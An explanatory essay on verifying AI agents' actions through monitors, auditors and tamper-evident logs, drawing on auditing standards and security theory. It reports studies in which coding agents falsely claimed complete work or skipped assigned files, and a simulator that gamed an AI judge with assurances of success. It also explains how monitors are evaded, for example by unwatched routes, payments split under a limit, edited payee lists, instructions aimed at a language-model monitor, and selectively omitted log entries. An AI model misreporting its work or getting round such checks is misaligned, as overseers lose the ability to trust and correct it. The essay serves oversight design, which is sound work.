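# Trusted intermediaries and software monitors as substitutes for checking automated actions directly

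## Automated actions, direct checks and their substitutes

An automated system acts when it changes something outside itself, for example by sending an email, moving money or altering a file. Ordinary software has done this for decades under fixed rules, but in an AI agent a language model chooses each next step. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the step by calling tools such as a web browser or a bank's payment interface. The harness usually also writes the log, a record of events that people read afterwards. The operator is the organisation that runs the agent and usually also manages its log.

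Someone other than the operator, such as a customer, an owner or a regulator, often needs to know what the agent did and cannot take the operator's word for it. The surest way for this relying party to find out is a direct check (direct verification), which means examining the action or its effect without relying on anyone's report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. A developer asked a coding agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist before the rest of the program looked for them. The developer checked directly by restarting the server and got the same errors, because the agent's routine discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

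Few people can check every automated action directly, so they rely on substitutes. One is a trusted intermediary, a person or organisation whose observation they accept in place of their own. Another is a monitor, software that observes actions and allows, blocks or flags them. A third is the log of actions. Auditors have long had to decide when such evidence is good enough, and AI agents raise the same problem at higher speed.

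### Ten thousand payments

Suppose a firm (the relying party) pays its bills through an agent that a software company (the operator) runs for it. The agent makes 10,000 payments a month. A bookkeeper at the firm can check 200 of them properly by finding the invoice, confirming that the goods came, and matching the amount and the account. For the other 9,800 payments, the firm has four other sources of evidence.

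| Source | What the firm learns | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | Which sums left the account, when, and for which destination | Whether the firm owed the money |
| The agent's own log | Which payments the agent ordered and against which invoice, including orders the bank refused | Whether the money moved, and whether the log is whole |
| Payment gateway (a monitor between agent and bank that can hold or refuse an order) | Which orders reached it, and which of them broke a rule on payee or amount | Payments by any other route, and whether an order within the rules made sense |
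| Outside auditor | Whether the payments examined match invoices, approvals and the bank's records | The payments not examined, and everything until the audit takes place |

A record's reliability depends on how it reaches the firm as well as on who made it. Under *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. A statement that the bank sends straight to the firm is both independent and directly obtained. If the agent downloads the same statement and forwards it, the record still comes from outside, but it has passed through the party being checked. The standard requires auditors in that position to learn how the company received and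 handled the file, and then to test either the file for changes or the controls over it. PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows them to skip the separate test if they find no more than a remote possibility that a change has made the file unreliable. That finding would be hard to reach if the agent had permission to edit files.

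An agent's account of its work can be either the log, in which the harness records each tool call as it occurs, or the summary the model writes afterwards. Yang and colleagues examined 435 such summaries from real coding sessions and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. Those agents wrote code, and the count includes claims that merely went further than the evidence, so the figure should not be applied to payments. The finding is still a good reason to ask for the harness's log instead of the summary. The PCAOB's standard for auditors has a similar rule that asking company staff is never sufficient by itself.

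### From action to response

A substitute has to preserve a sequence of six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **The action happens.** It may take a route that nobody watches. If the agent can also pay by card, the gateway never handles those orders. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that an observer is in a position to see.
2. **Something observes it.** The observer may see an order and mistake it for a transfer. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how customers use its Claude models, the company could see Claude ordering financial trades but had no way to determine whether anyone executed them.
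3. **Somebody or something writes a record.** An entry may be missing (a failure of completeness), or someone may alter it later (a failure of integrity). Tamper-evident logs help with the alterations and do much less about the gaps.
4. **Someone reads it.** Often nobody does. An operator who sees every tool call may still miss the one consequential call among hundreds, as Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, point out.
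5. **A verdict follows.** The reader may credit the description instead of the deed. Yang and colleagues cite a simulator that predicted what an agent's tools would return. It learned to add assurances of success to its predictions, and an AI judge's scores rose while accuracy did not.
6. **A response comes.** It may come late, or the person who learns of the payment may have no power to recall it. Information is insufficient for reducing risk, Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, argues, unless people have working processes for acting on it.

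The losses compound, so if each of the five steps after the action works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, the whole sequence works about 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). Independence is probably too generous an assumption. For example, an agent that can edit its own log can corrupt the record, which then makes the reading and the verdict wrong too.

Zhu and Cai begin their version of this chain earlier, with whether the agent interpreted the request correctly and whether the person who made it had the authority to. They add that an agent's fluent explanation verifies none of the links, while transaction receipts, checksums and database fields can, because they exist independently of the model's account.

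### Did it happen, was it permitted, was it wise?

These three questions can have different answers, as the payments example shows, though people tend to treat them as one. Suppose a fraudster poses as the firm's paper merchant and sends the firm new bank details. The agent then pays a genuine $4,000 invoice into the fraudster's account. The payment happens as the log records it. It is permitted, because the invoice has approval, the sum is under the agent's limit and no rule bars a change of account, but it is still a mistake. The bank statement, the log and the gateway could all be in order, and the firm would discover the mistake when the merchant complained.

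Whether an action happened as reported is the easiest of the three to settle from outside. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) compared agents' final reports with the actual state of the system in a set of experiments on the interfaces through which agents use tools. Agents sometimes claimed success when the effect was absent, and sometimes reported failure or doubt when it was already there. With payments, the second error is the more expensive one, because an agent that wrongly believes a transfer failed may send it again. Where agents had done part of a task and overstated it, a verification step raised the share of correct final claims by 52 percentage points over 27 paired runs (95% confidence interval 26 to 78). The sample is small, and the step brought no gain for a GPT model that already reported cautiously.

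"As reported" also covers two separate claims, which auditors call occurrence (the recorded transactions took place) and completeness (the records include every transaction they should). The firm can test occurrence by looking for log entries in the bank's records. To test completeness, it has to look in the log for each debit on the bank statement.

Whether an action was permitted depends on rules that someone must have written down. Zhu and Cai give the example of "handle my travel", an instruction that sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket. Where a rule does exist, software can often apply it, and an auditor can inspect records for evidence of authorisation. Rules can rarely settle whether an action was wise. Zhu and Cai expect goals of that kind to need domain-specific tests and, where ambiguity remains, the judgement of an accountable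 person.

### Observing and preventing

A gateway can stop a payment if it sits in the path of the order and has the power to refuse it. If it only flags orders and lets them through, it reports a payment sooner than a bank statement does but likewise cannot stop it. Zhu and Cai make the same distinction for human oversight: when an agent has already taken an irreversible step before it asks, the person has been notified but has no control.

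An engineering post by Anthropic describes a monitor that can block actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In one case, an agent tried to share a script through an outside code-sharing service for debugging, and the monitor blocked the command because the user might consider the contents confidential. Most actions never reach the classifier that makes these decisions because standing rules allow them first. Those rules include a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search.

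Prevention makes some claims true without anyone having to check them. If the gateway works and refuses every order above $10,000, then no larger payment went through it, whether or not anyone reads its records. The firm learns only that the payments it let through broke none of the gateway's rules. Logs can be reviewed later, which is useful because, as Chan notes, people may recognise some behaviour as harmful only long after it occurred, when a real-time monitor has already let it through.

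### When a substitute is adequate

The question can now take an exact form. A substitute is adequate for a stated claim if the claim could not be false while the substitute reports it true, or could be so only with a known and acceptable probability. In symbols, for a claim C and a tolerance ε that the relying party sets in advance:

P(C is false | the substitute reports C as true) ≤ ε

Whether a source is adequate therefore depends on the claim being checked. A statement that comes straight from the bank can hardly be wrong about whether $4,000 left the firm's account on 3 March, because a debit is an entry in the bank's books. But it provides almost no evidence that the money reached the paper merchant.

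The claim also has to be stated, which is harder than it sounds. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that check their own work, counts something as verification only if the agent actively obtains external evidence once the work exists, for example by running a test. Remarking that the result "looks correct" does not count, and a narrow check verifies only the property it checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they had instructions to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The paper recommends that a claim of verification specify what the check covered and where, separately from any statement of confidence.

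Whether a substitute is reliable enough also depends on how many actions the claim covers. Suppose a substitute has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly reporting each payment as correct, independently of the others. That error rate is excellent for a claim about a single payment, but a claim that all 10,000 payments in a month were correct would be wrong about 63% of the time.

Finally, the firm has to know the probability, and a monitor's miss rate (the share of harmful actions it passes) is not enough to determine it. A gateway might miss 10% of bad payments and never stop a good one. If 100 of the month's payments are bad, 10 get through, and about 0.1% of the payments it passes are bad. If 1,000 are bad, 100 get through, and the figure is about 1.1%. The gateway is the same in both cases, so a firm that doesn't know how often its agent errs cannot tell whether the gateway is adequate, even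 if the gateway's measured error rates are good.

### Why people use substitutes at all

The obvious obstacle to checking every action directly is volume. Claude Code asks users by default to approve each action, yet Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users were still watching, and interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets the gradual shift as a sign of growing trust, and perhaps partly as users setting the product to their own preferences. The effect of volume is clearer in its data on agents that customers build on Claude through its public API, where people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, according to Anthropic,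 is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Speed is also an obstacle. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes agents as operating at a speed and scale that defy traditional monitoring, but notes that developers can design them to produce detailed records automatically, which human agents do not.

Sometimes the relying party cannot check an action directly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, consider an agent A that delegates a task to B, which passes part of it to C. B may not want to expose its supplier to its client, or privacy law may forbid C to reveal its data. As a practical solution, they propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then has to judge how well B monitors, and they suggest that a trusted third party certify this, which means A must trust the certifier.

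Sometimes the relying party could check directly but would not understand what it saw. The PCAOB, for example, does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. When auditors use the work of a company's specialist, they must assess the specialist's skill and the company's influence over the specialist.

Direct checks are also fallible, so they don't set an upper limit on how well a substitute can perform. Bookkeepers get tired and approve invoices that look like last month's. The PCAOB warns that watching a procedure gives evidence only about the time it was watched, and that people may work differently when an auditor is present. Careful readers with plenty of time also disagree. When two of Yang's colleagues independently sorted agents' misstatements into eleven types, their agreement averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

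A monitor should be compared with what a person would actually catch. Suppose a bookkeeper checks 200 of a month's 10,000 payments and spots 95% of the bad ones among them. If bad payments are scattered at random, she finds about 2% of all the bad payments that month. A monitor that checks all 10,000 and catches 60% of the bad ones finds about thirty times as many. However, the monitor is likely to miss the same kind of bad payment every month, and a fraudster who learns which kind can keep using it. He cannot predict which payments the bookkeeper will check if she chooses them at random.

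## Software monitors that every action must pass

A monitor is most useful when no action can take effect without passing through it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed such a monitor to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program he liked. Because nobody could vet all those programs in advance, the panel proposed a reference monitor, which would check each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. An AI agent poses a similar problem because it has legitimate access to the firm's systems and nobody can predict every step it will take.

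The panel set three requirements:

- Every reference goes through the monitor. If the check is off for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the requirements themselves.
- No program can tamper with the monitor.
- The monitor is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in all cases.

Checking every reference is usually called complete mediation, a principle from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that a monitor refuses anything its designers did not anticipate.

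Anderson used the requirements to explain why a commercial system of the time was insecure. On the Honeywell 635, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But for input and output, the program called the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that check suspended. GCOS III did not qualify as the monitor itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse fully, and testers had already broken into it.

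Claude Code's monitor likewise includes the exempt tools and the standing rules that let most actions skip Anthropic's classifier, so both need the same scrutiny as the rest of it. A large language model cannot meet the size requirement for a monitor, because nobody knows how to completely analyse a network with billions of parameters.

### Trusting the monitor instead of the agent

The argument for relying on a reference monitor has four premises:

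1. Every action that the policy covers passes through the monitor.
2. The agent cannot change the monitor or falsify what reaches it.
3. The monitor can stop an action before it takes effect.
4. The monitor applies the policy correctly to any sequence of actions.

If all four hold, no action that breaches the policy takes effect. A firm can let an agent it doesn't understand pay its bills and still know that the agent never paid more than $10,000 at a time. Instead of checking 10,000 payments a month directly, the firm checks one program and the routes around it. It also no longer needs to know how often the agent errs, because the gateway blocks every payment that breaks the rule.

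Coverage is probably the premise that fails most often. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The rule works only if its author has identified every way to send a message, some of which may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent that can run shell commands might send text out through its email tool, a script that contacts a mail server, a calendar invitation or a comment on a public code repository. Instead of listing these routes, an operator can remove something they all need. If only the gateway holds the credentials for the bank account, the bank will reject a transfer order from anywhere else. The operator has to repeat this whenever someone gives the agent a new tool or a company card.

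An agent can tamper with a monitor without attacking its code, for example by editing a gateway's list of approved payees if the list sits in a folder the agent can edit. Schneider describes a less obvious weakness in monitors that engineers have sped up with a filter, which forwards only the steps that would change the monitor's state. A program that corrupts the filter can get past the monitor without altering it. A language model used as a monitor is also vulnerable because it must read text that the agent wrote, and that text can contain instructions.

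A monitor also cannot prevent every violation by stopping actions. Suppose a policy forbids keeping any user waiting more than 30 seconds for a resource. The monitor can measure the wait, but it cannot stop time from passing, so halting an action would not prevent the violation.

The remaining requirement is correctness, which is relative to the policy as written. An agent limited to $10,000 per payment can get $12,000 past a gateway that judges each order alone by paying it in two halves. A gateway that keeps a running total for each payee will catch this. Attacking the monitor to look for flaws is useful but cannot establish that it is correct. Anderson observed that if a "tiger team" attacked a computer system and found no flaw, the only conclusion would be that the system's security was unknown. In 1972 that was still hypothetical, since every known attempt had succeeded.

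### What a monitor can decide while the agent runs

Even a flawless monitor works with limited information. It has a record of what the agent has done so far, but not of what the agent will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce under those conditions if its only remedy is to halt the target. He proved that they must all be safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. If P is the set of acceptable runs, P is a safety property when every unacceptable run σ has a finite beginning from which it cannot recover:

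σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every continuation τ

Here σ[..i] means the first i steps of σ. The monitor watches for such a beginning and stops the agent before the step that would complete it.

A monitor that enforces the policy "no external email before approval" needs two states, "waiting" and "approved". In the waiting state, the agent may read files and write to colleagues, and an approval moves the monitor to the approved state. If the agent tries to send an external email before then, the monitor has no permitted transition and blocks it. The monitor can do this immediately because no later event could make that email acceptable. A more careful version would store a fingerprint of each approved message and its recipient, because otherwise one approval would allow every later external email.

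No finite record can refute the policy "every request is eventually answered", because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. Policies like this, which any finite run can still go on to satisfy, are called liveness properties. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this policy, because a halted agent answers nobody. The usual fix is to add a deadline. "Every request is answered within two days" is a safety property, and a monitor can report a breach as soon as the two days are up, but it still can't make the agent answer. Schneider gives a similar example in which a customer pays for a service. His monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else until it has delivered, but the seller can stop without delivering.

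Monitors that can respond to an action in more ways can enforce more policies. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors called edit automata, which can suppress a program's action or insert one on its behalf. Such a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program carries on as if they had gone through, then release them once the series is acceptable, much as databases treat transactions. It can therefore enforce the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit, by holding back every action until the audit happens. If the audit never happens, none of the actions take effect.

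The technique works for renewal properties, where an endless run is acceptable exactly when it returns to an acceptable state again and again. Requests to a busy agent don't follow that pattern. Suppose the agent always receives the next request before it has answered the current one. It answers every request but always has at least one outstanding, so a monitor that waits until none are outstanding will wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this argument about programs that open and close resources, and conclude that a monitor can enforce the policy only if there is a single resource.

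Holding actions back also requires that the agent can continue without their results. Ligatti and colleagues give email as a case where it can't. A monitor cannot hold a message until it sees how the program uses the reply, because no reply will come until the message is sent. Most of what makes agents useful involves outside systems that respond. Payments can be easier to hold back. A gateway can collect a day's orders and release them together once the bookkeeper has seen the total, provided the agent does not need the bank's confirmation for its next step.

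The policy "no secret influences public output" is harder still. Suppose an agent has read confidential plans to close an office, and then posts a public advertisement for a cleaner there on a three-month contract. The agent may have chosen three months because of the plans, or because that is the usual term. To find out, one would need to know what the agent would have posted if the plans had been different and the public facts the same. The monitor's record of the one run that took place can't show this, however complete it is. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name hyperproperties for policies that can depend on a system's possible runs taken together. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty is a set of such sets.

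Blocking can even make the leak worse. Removing some of a system's possible runs never breaks a safety property, but Schneider points out that it can break secrecy, because a system can keep a secret over the full set of runs and fail to keep it over a subset. If a monitor stops the advertisement only when a closure is planned, anyone who notices that the advertisement is missing learns of the closure.

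Monitors described as preventing leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule that implies secrecy. One such rule bans sending anything after reading a file. An agent that obeys it cannot send the file's contents, but it cannot send anything else either. That may be acceptable for a program that reads one confidential file and then computes something, but it would make an assistant that reads and answers email useless.

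### Events and their meaning

These policies all work only if the monitor can recognise an approval, an answer or a secret, but it receives events such as a file write or a network call. The rule "Do not send text that identifies a patient" is not written in terms of such events. A filter can search outgoing text for names and record numbers, but it would pass "the retired lighthouse keeper we admitted on Tuesday", which identifies one man to everybody in a small town. It might also stop a leaflet about Parkinson's disease because Parkinson is a surname. Whether a text identifies someone depends partly on what its readers already know, and a monitor has no access to that.

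The size of the gap depends on where the monitor is placed. The table shows a hospital agent emailing a discharge summary to an outside address.

| Position | What the monitor receives | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A program opens an encrypted connection to a mail server and sends 48 kilobytes | Anything that depends on the content, and actions that other machines carry out for the agent |
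| Tool interface | A call to the email tool, with the recipient, subject and text | Any route that avoids the tool, such as a script that the agent writes and runs |
| Text of the conversation | The model's statement that it is sending the summary to the patient's doctor | Whatever the model does without mentioning it, or describes wrongly |

A monitor in the operating system has the best coverage, since every program on the machine depends on the system for files and network connections. But Schneider calls the operating system's concepts a coarse basis for policy, so people often have to enforce an approximation of the rule they want.

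Actions are easier to interpret at the tool interface if the tools are narrow. For example, an email tool receives the recipient and the text as separate fields, and a payment tool receives an amount. But an agent that operates a web browser may produce only a click at a screen position, and a monitor would also need the page to determine that the click means "send".

The purpose of an action matters for judging whether it was wise, and is likely to appear only in the conversation. But the conversation is the agent's own account, and agents misreport their work often enough that it should not be the only evidence used to decide what happened.

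Monitors in different positions work best together. For example, the tool gateway can apply rules about recipients and amounts, while the operating system blocks all other network connections so that the agent can't bypass the gateway. Adding monitors this way is safe in principle, because if each one can halt the agent, together they enforce all their policies.

### Rules about time, applied to AI agents

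In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) built TRAC, a system for monitoring AI agents. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads the agent's inputs and outputs and decides which basic statements are true at each step, such as "the agent sent an external email". A separate monitor, an ordinary program, then applies rules about the order of events. Two further components, a predictor and an intervenor, are meant to prevent violations.

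The rules are formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually") to ordinary logic. Two of the policies above look like this:

□(external email → approved)

□(request → ◇answer)

After every step, the monitor rewrites the formula to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. If the agent sends an external email without approval, the email rule becomes False and the monitor reports a violation. If a request arrives and the agent doesn't answer it in that step, the request rule becomes ◇answer ∧ □(request → ◇answer), which means the agent must still answer and the original rule still applies. That formula can never become False, so the verdict remains "not violated or satisfied yet" however long the customer waits. This logic can't express secrecy between runs, because a formula can refer to only one run at a time (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues,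 2014).

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor's verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are always right if the labeller assigns every relevant true statement and no false ones. The rewriting can leave a rule undecided when its outcome is already certain, though this seems rare in practice.

TRAC was tested against language models that judged whole logs directly. The logs came from agents in three simulated settings: a delivery problem with trucks and 20 packages, a cooking game and a set of science exercises. The rules included "package 2 should be delivered before package 1" and "if you take an item, you have to examine it in the next step". Over 40 runs, TRAC found violations more reliably than the judges did, and even small models used as labellers beat the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges worked examples and the correct labels for every step did not reliably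 help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as with recognising the events.

A second experiment tested this directly with artificial logs whose events were trivial to label. The task was to determine whether event A occurred and event B came later, with the gap between them ranging from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps, and their answers became nearly random. Frontier models handled this simple rule, but when the rule had many branches, their accuracy also fell as the gap grew. Stronger models will probably do better, but that is a weak reason to use one for a task that a short program does without error once the labels are right.

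The labels are often wrong. On the cooking and science tasks, the models labelled statements with 0.98 or 0.99 accuracy, except for one small model that scored 0.87 on cooking. On the delivery task, every model scored between 0.77 and 0.79, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. Even small error rates matter because a rule about a long run depends on many labels. If a rule needs one label per step and each label independently has a 98% chance of being right, all the labels in a 50-step run will be right only 36% of the time.

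The test also favored TRAC because the researchers established the true violations by running TRAC's own monitor on perfect labels. The comparison therefore could not reveal whether a formula misstated its rule. The researchers translated the cooking and science rules into logic by hand, and they acknowledge that vague rules may be difficult to translate at all.

To prevent violations, the predictor samples several possible continuations from the agent's model and counts how many break a rule within the next three steps. If the share is too high, the intervenor acts by drawing five new outputs and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, adding a reminder of the threatened rule to the prompt, or handing the step to a substitute model. Every combination of model and setting had fewer violations under at least one of these interventions, without a significant loss in task performance.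 But none guarantees compliance, and the best one varied, so an operator would have to test them on its own agent. The predictor samples future steps without any new input from the world, so it may miss a violation that begins with an unexpected reply, such as a bank refusing a payment.

### A simple controller in reserve

Halting is a reasonable last resort for a payment agent, but it would be disastrous for an aircraft in flight. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed a control design for such cases, called Simplex, in the 1990s. Most of the time, a complex controller runs the machine. It performs well, but nobody can fully verify it, so a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A decision module, also simple enough to verify, monitors the machine's state and switches to the backup before the machine reaches a state from which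 the backup can't keep it safe.

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a boundary it must not cross. The simple controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, so the drone needs 50 metres to stop (20² ÷ (2 × 4)). If the decision module checks ten times a second, the drone may travel another 2 metres between checks. The module must therefore hand control to the simple controller at least 52 metres from the boundary, plus an allowance for sensor error and any acceleration between checks. The proof that the drone stays inside depends on those figures and the simple controller, not on the complex controller, which could be a neural network or contain a serious bug.

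The standards organisation ASTM International has turned this idea into an aviation standard, F3269. The first version, published in 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft systems more generally. The standard describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function through run-time assurance, in which a safety monitor checks the aircraft's behaviour during flight and a switch passes control to a recovery function when necessary. The monitor, the switch and the recovery function must meet the assurance requirements that the complex function cannot.

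In terms of the earlier theory, Simplex enforces a safety property by replacing actions, and Schneider regards replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one as not materially different from halting. Simplex adds a guarantee about what happens after the monitor intervenes. TRAC's substitute model looks similar but has no such guarantee. In the experiments, it was the same language model, prompted only to obey the rules, and nobody had verified that it would.

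An operator who wants the stronger version for an agent needs a fallback that works safely from every state in which it might take over. The drone's engineers can calculate those states from the laws of motion, but there are no comparable laws for an office. A single payment has an easy fallback. The gateway holds the order and refers it to the bookkeeper, and the worst outcome is usually a late fee. But if the agent is moving the firm's supplier records to a new database and has already deleted half of the old ones, stopping leaves the firm without a complete set in either database. The monitor would have to intervene before the first deletion, or require a backup that makes stopping safe.

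## What a log can and cannot prove

If no monitor stopped an action, anyone who wants to know about it later usually has to rely on a log. The log's value depends on whether its entries are complete, unaltered and true.

A log's integrity, completeness and truth can each fail while the others hold. Suppose the firm's agent made 10,000 payments in March, but its log lists 9,999 because one went through a company card. The log is incomplete, but it has integrity if nobody has altered the file since. An entry might also be false, naming the paper merchant when the money went to a fraudster's account. Cryptographers have developed very good ways to show that a log has integrity, but these do little to show that it is complete or true.

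### Chaining the entries

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 32-byte hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash or to recover a text from its hash.

In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it. If H is the hash function and e₁, e₂ and e₃ are three payments, then:

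h₁ = H(e₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, e₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, e₃)

If someone changes the second payment from $4,000 to $400, h₂ no longer matches, and correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong. But a forger who can write to the file can recompute every hash from the second entry onwards and produce a valid chain. The chain therefore protects the log only if someone has kept a copy of h₃ or a later hash where the forger can't change it. This is still a big improvement, because 32 bytes are much easier to guard than a whole log.

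Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a way to protect old entries even after an attacker takes over the machine that stores them. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere begin with a shared secret key. For each new entry, the logging machine does three things:

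1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for the newest hash. Nobody can produce this tag without the key.
3. It replaces the key with a hash of the key and destroys the old one.

An attacker who takes over after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. He cannot run the hash function backwards to recover the earlier keys, so he cannot forge tags for the first 500 entries. The trusted machine still has the original key, so it can derive all the others and check every tag.

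The attacker can still delete entries, and the trusted machine will detect this only when the logging machine next reports to it. No method can protect entries made after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine records. This is a serious limitation for a firm that relies on an operator's log, because the design assumes that the logging machine starts out uncompromised, while an operator who wants to deceive a customer controls it from the first entry.

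Schneier and Kelsey intended the scheme for machines without a constant, reliable connection. A logging machine that has one can instead send each entry to the trusted machine as it creates it. An agent in a data centre can usually do this.

### Proofs from a tree of hashes

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) considers a log-keeper that nobody trusts at any stage. The log-keeper writes and signs the entire log, and auditors check for tampering by demanding proofs from it. With a hash chain, an auditor has to go through all the entries between the one in question and the latest hash. For a log of 80 million events, that could mean 800 megabytes of data, compared with 3 kilobytes for the paper's prototype.

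The saving comes from a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. For a log of eight payments, the log-keeper hashes each payment to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes neighbouring pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and hashes those in pairs to get h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈. Hashing the last two together gives a single value, the root, which changes if any payment changes.

To prove that payment 3 is in the log, the log-keeper sends the firm the payment and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The firm hashes the payment and combines the result with h₄ to get h₃₄. Combining that with h₁₂ gives h₁₋₄, and combining that with h₅₋₈ gives the root. If this matches the root that the firm already has, the payment is in the log. Such an inclusion proof grows by only one hash each time the log doubles in size, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), or 640 bytes.

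A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the firm saved the root, h₁₋₄, when the log held four payments. Once there are eight, the log-keeper sends h₅₋₈, and the firm combines it with the saved root. If the result is the current root, nobody has changed the first four payments. Other log sizes can require more hashes, but never more than 21 for a log of a million entries.

*Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) applies both proofs to the certificates that browsers use to check whether a website is genuine. A certificate authority might give an impostor a certificate for a bank's domain without the bank knowing. If authorities enter their certificates in public logs, the bank can look for certificates for its domain that it did not request. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp that commits the log's operator to including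 the certificate within a fixed period. If the log cannot produce an inclusion proof after that, the timestamp is evidence against the operator. The 2021 revision, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, keeps both proofs.

### Different histories for different readers

Both proofs depend on a root that the log-keeper supplies, and the mathematics doesn't prevent the log-keeper from keeping two trees. Suppose the agent never paid a supplier's $9,000 invoice. The log-keeper could show the supplier a log that includes the payment and show the firm a log without it, which would match the firm's bank statement. Each would receive valid proofs for the version it saw.

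The supplier and the firm can discover the deception by comparing roots. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries prove that the log-keeper misbehaved. If one log is longer, they can ask for a consistency proof between the two roots, which the log-keeper cannot produce if the histories conflict. Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits an event to pass the signed root to auditors immediately. At least one auditor must be honest, and some auditor must check each root. If the log-keeper knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with the entries that root covers.

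People may not bother to compare roots afterwards. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026), a design for logging AI agents, therefore adopts witness cosigning, in which several outside parties sign each checkpoint before readers accept it. A checkpoint is a signed root for the log at a particular length. If each witness demands a consistency proof before signing, the log-keeper cannot maintain two histories unless the witnesses collude. Witnesses don't have to see the payments, which protects confidentiality but also means they cannot tell whether the payments are real.

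### When two histories leave the same records

With these methods, a log-keeper can show that nobody has altered the log and that everyone is reading the same version. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that this is not enough to support a claim that every action complied with a policy. The proof uses a simple model:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one it didn't take.
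- Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, are outside the audited party's control. They accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records.
- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it.
- A record is complete if it holds every event of its kind in its period.

A "world" is one possible history and the records it left, consistent with these assumptions. To judge a claim, an auditor applies a rule to the records and reaches one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

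The central lemma concerns two worlds in which the auditor reads identical records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both, because it has to give the same verdict for the same records, and either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of the worlds.

An agent might send emails a and b with valid approval and log both. If it also sent email c without approval and left it out, its log would be the same, so the log cannot show whether every email had approval.

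Three corollaries follow.

**Coverage.** A sound rule can never return "supported" if, whatever actually happened, the agent could have taken one more action that broke the policy without changing the independent records the auditor reads. This is always the case when the auditor reads only the audited party's records, because that party can omit the action.

**Authorization.** A policy may require a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient and attachment. If only the audited party recorded the approval, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved the action, so no sound rule can return "supported". The same is true if an independent record of the approval omits a required detail, such as the recipient.

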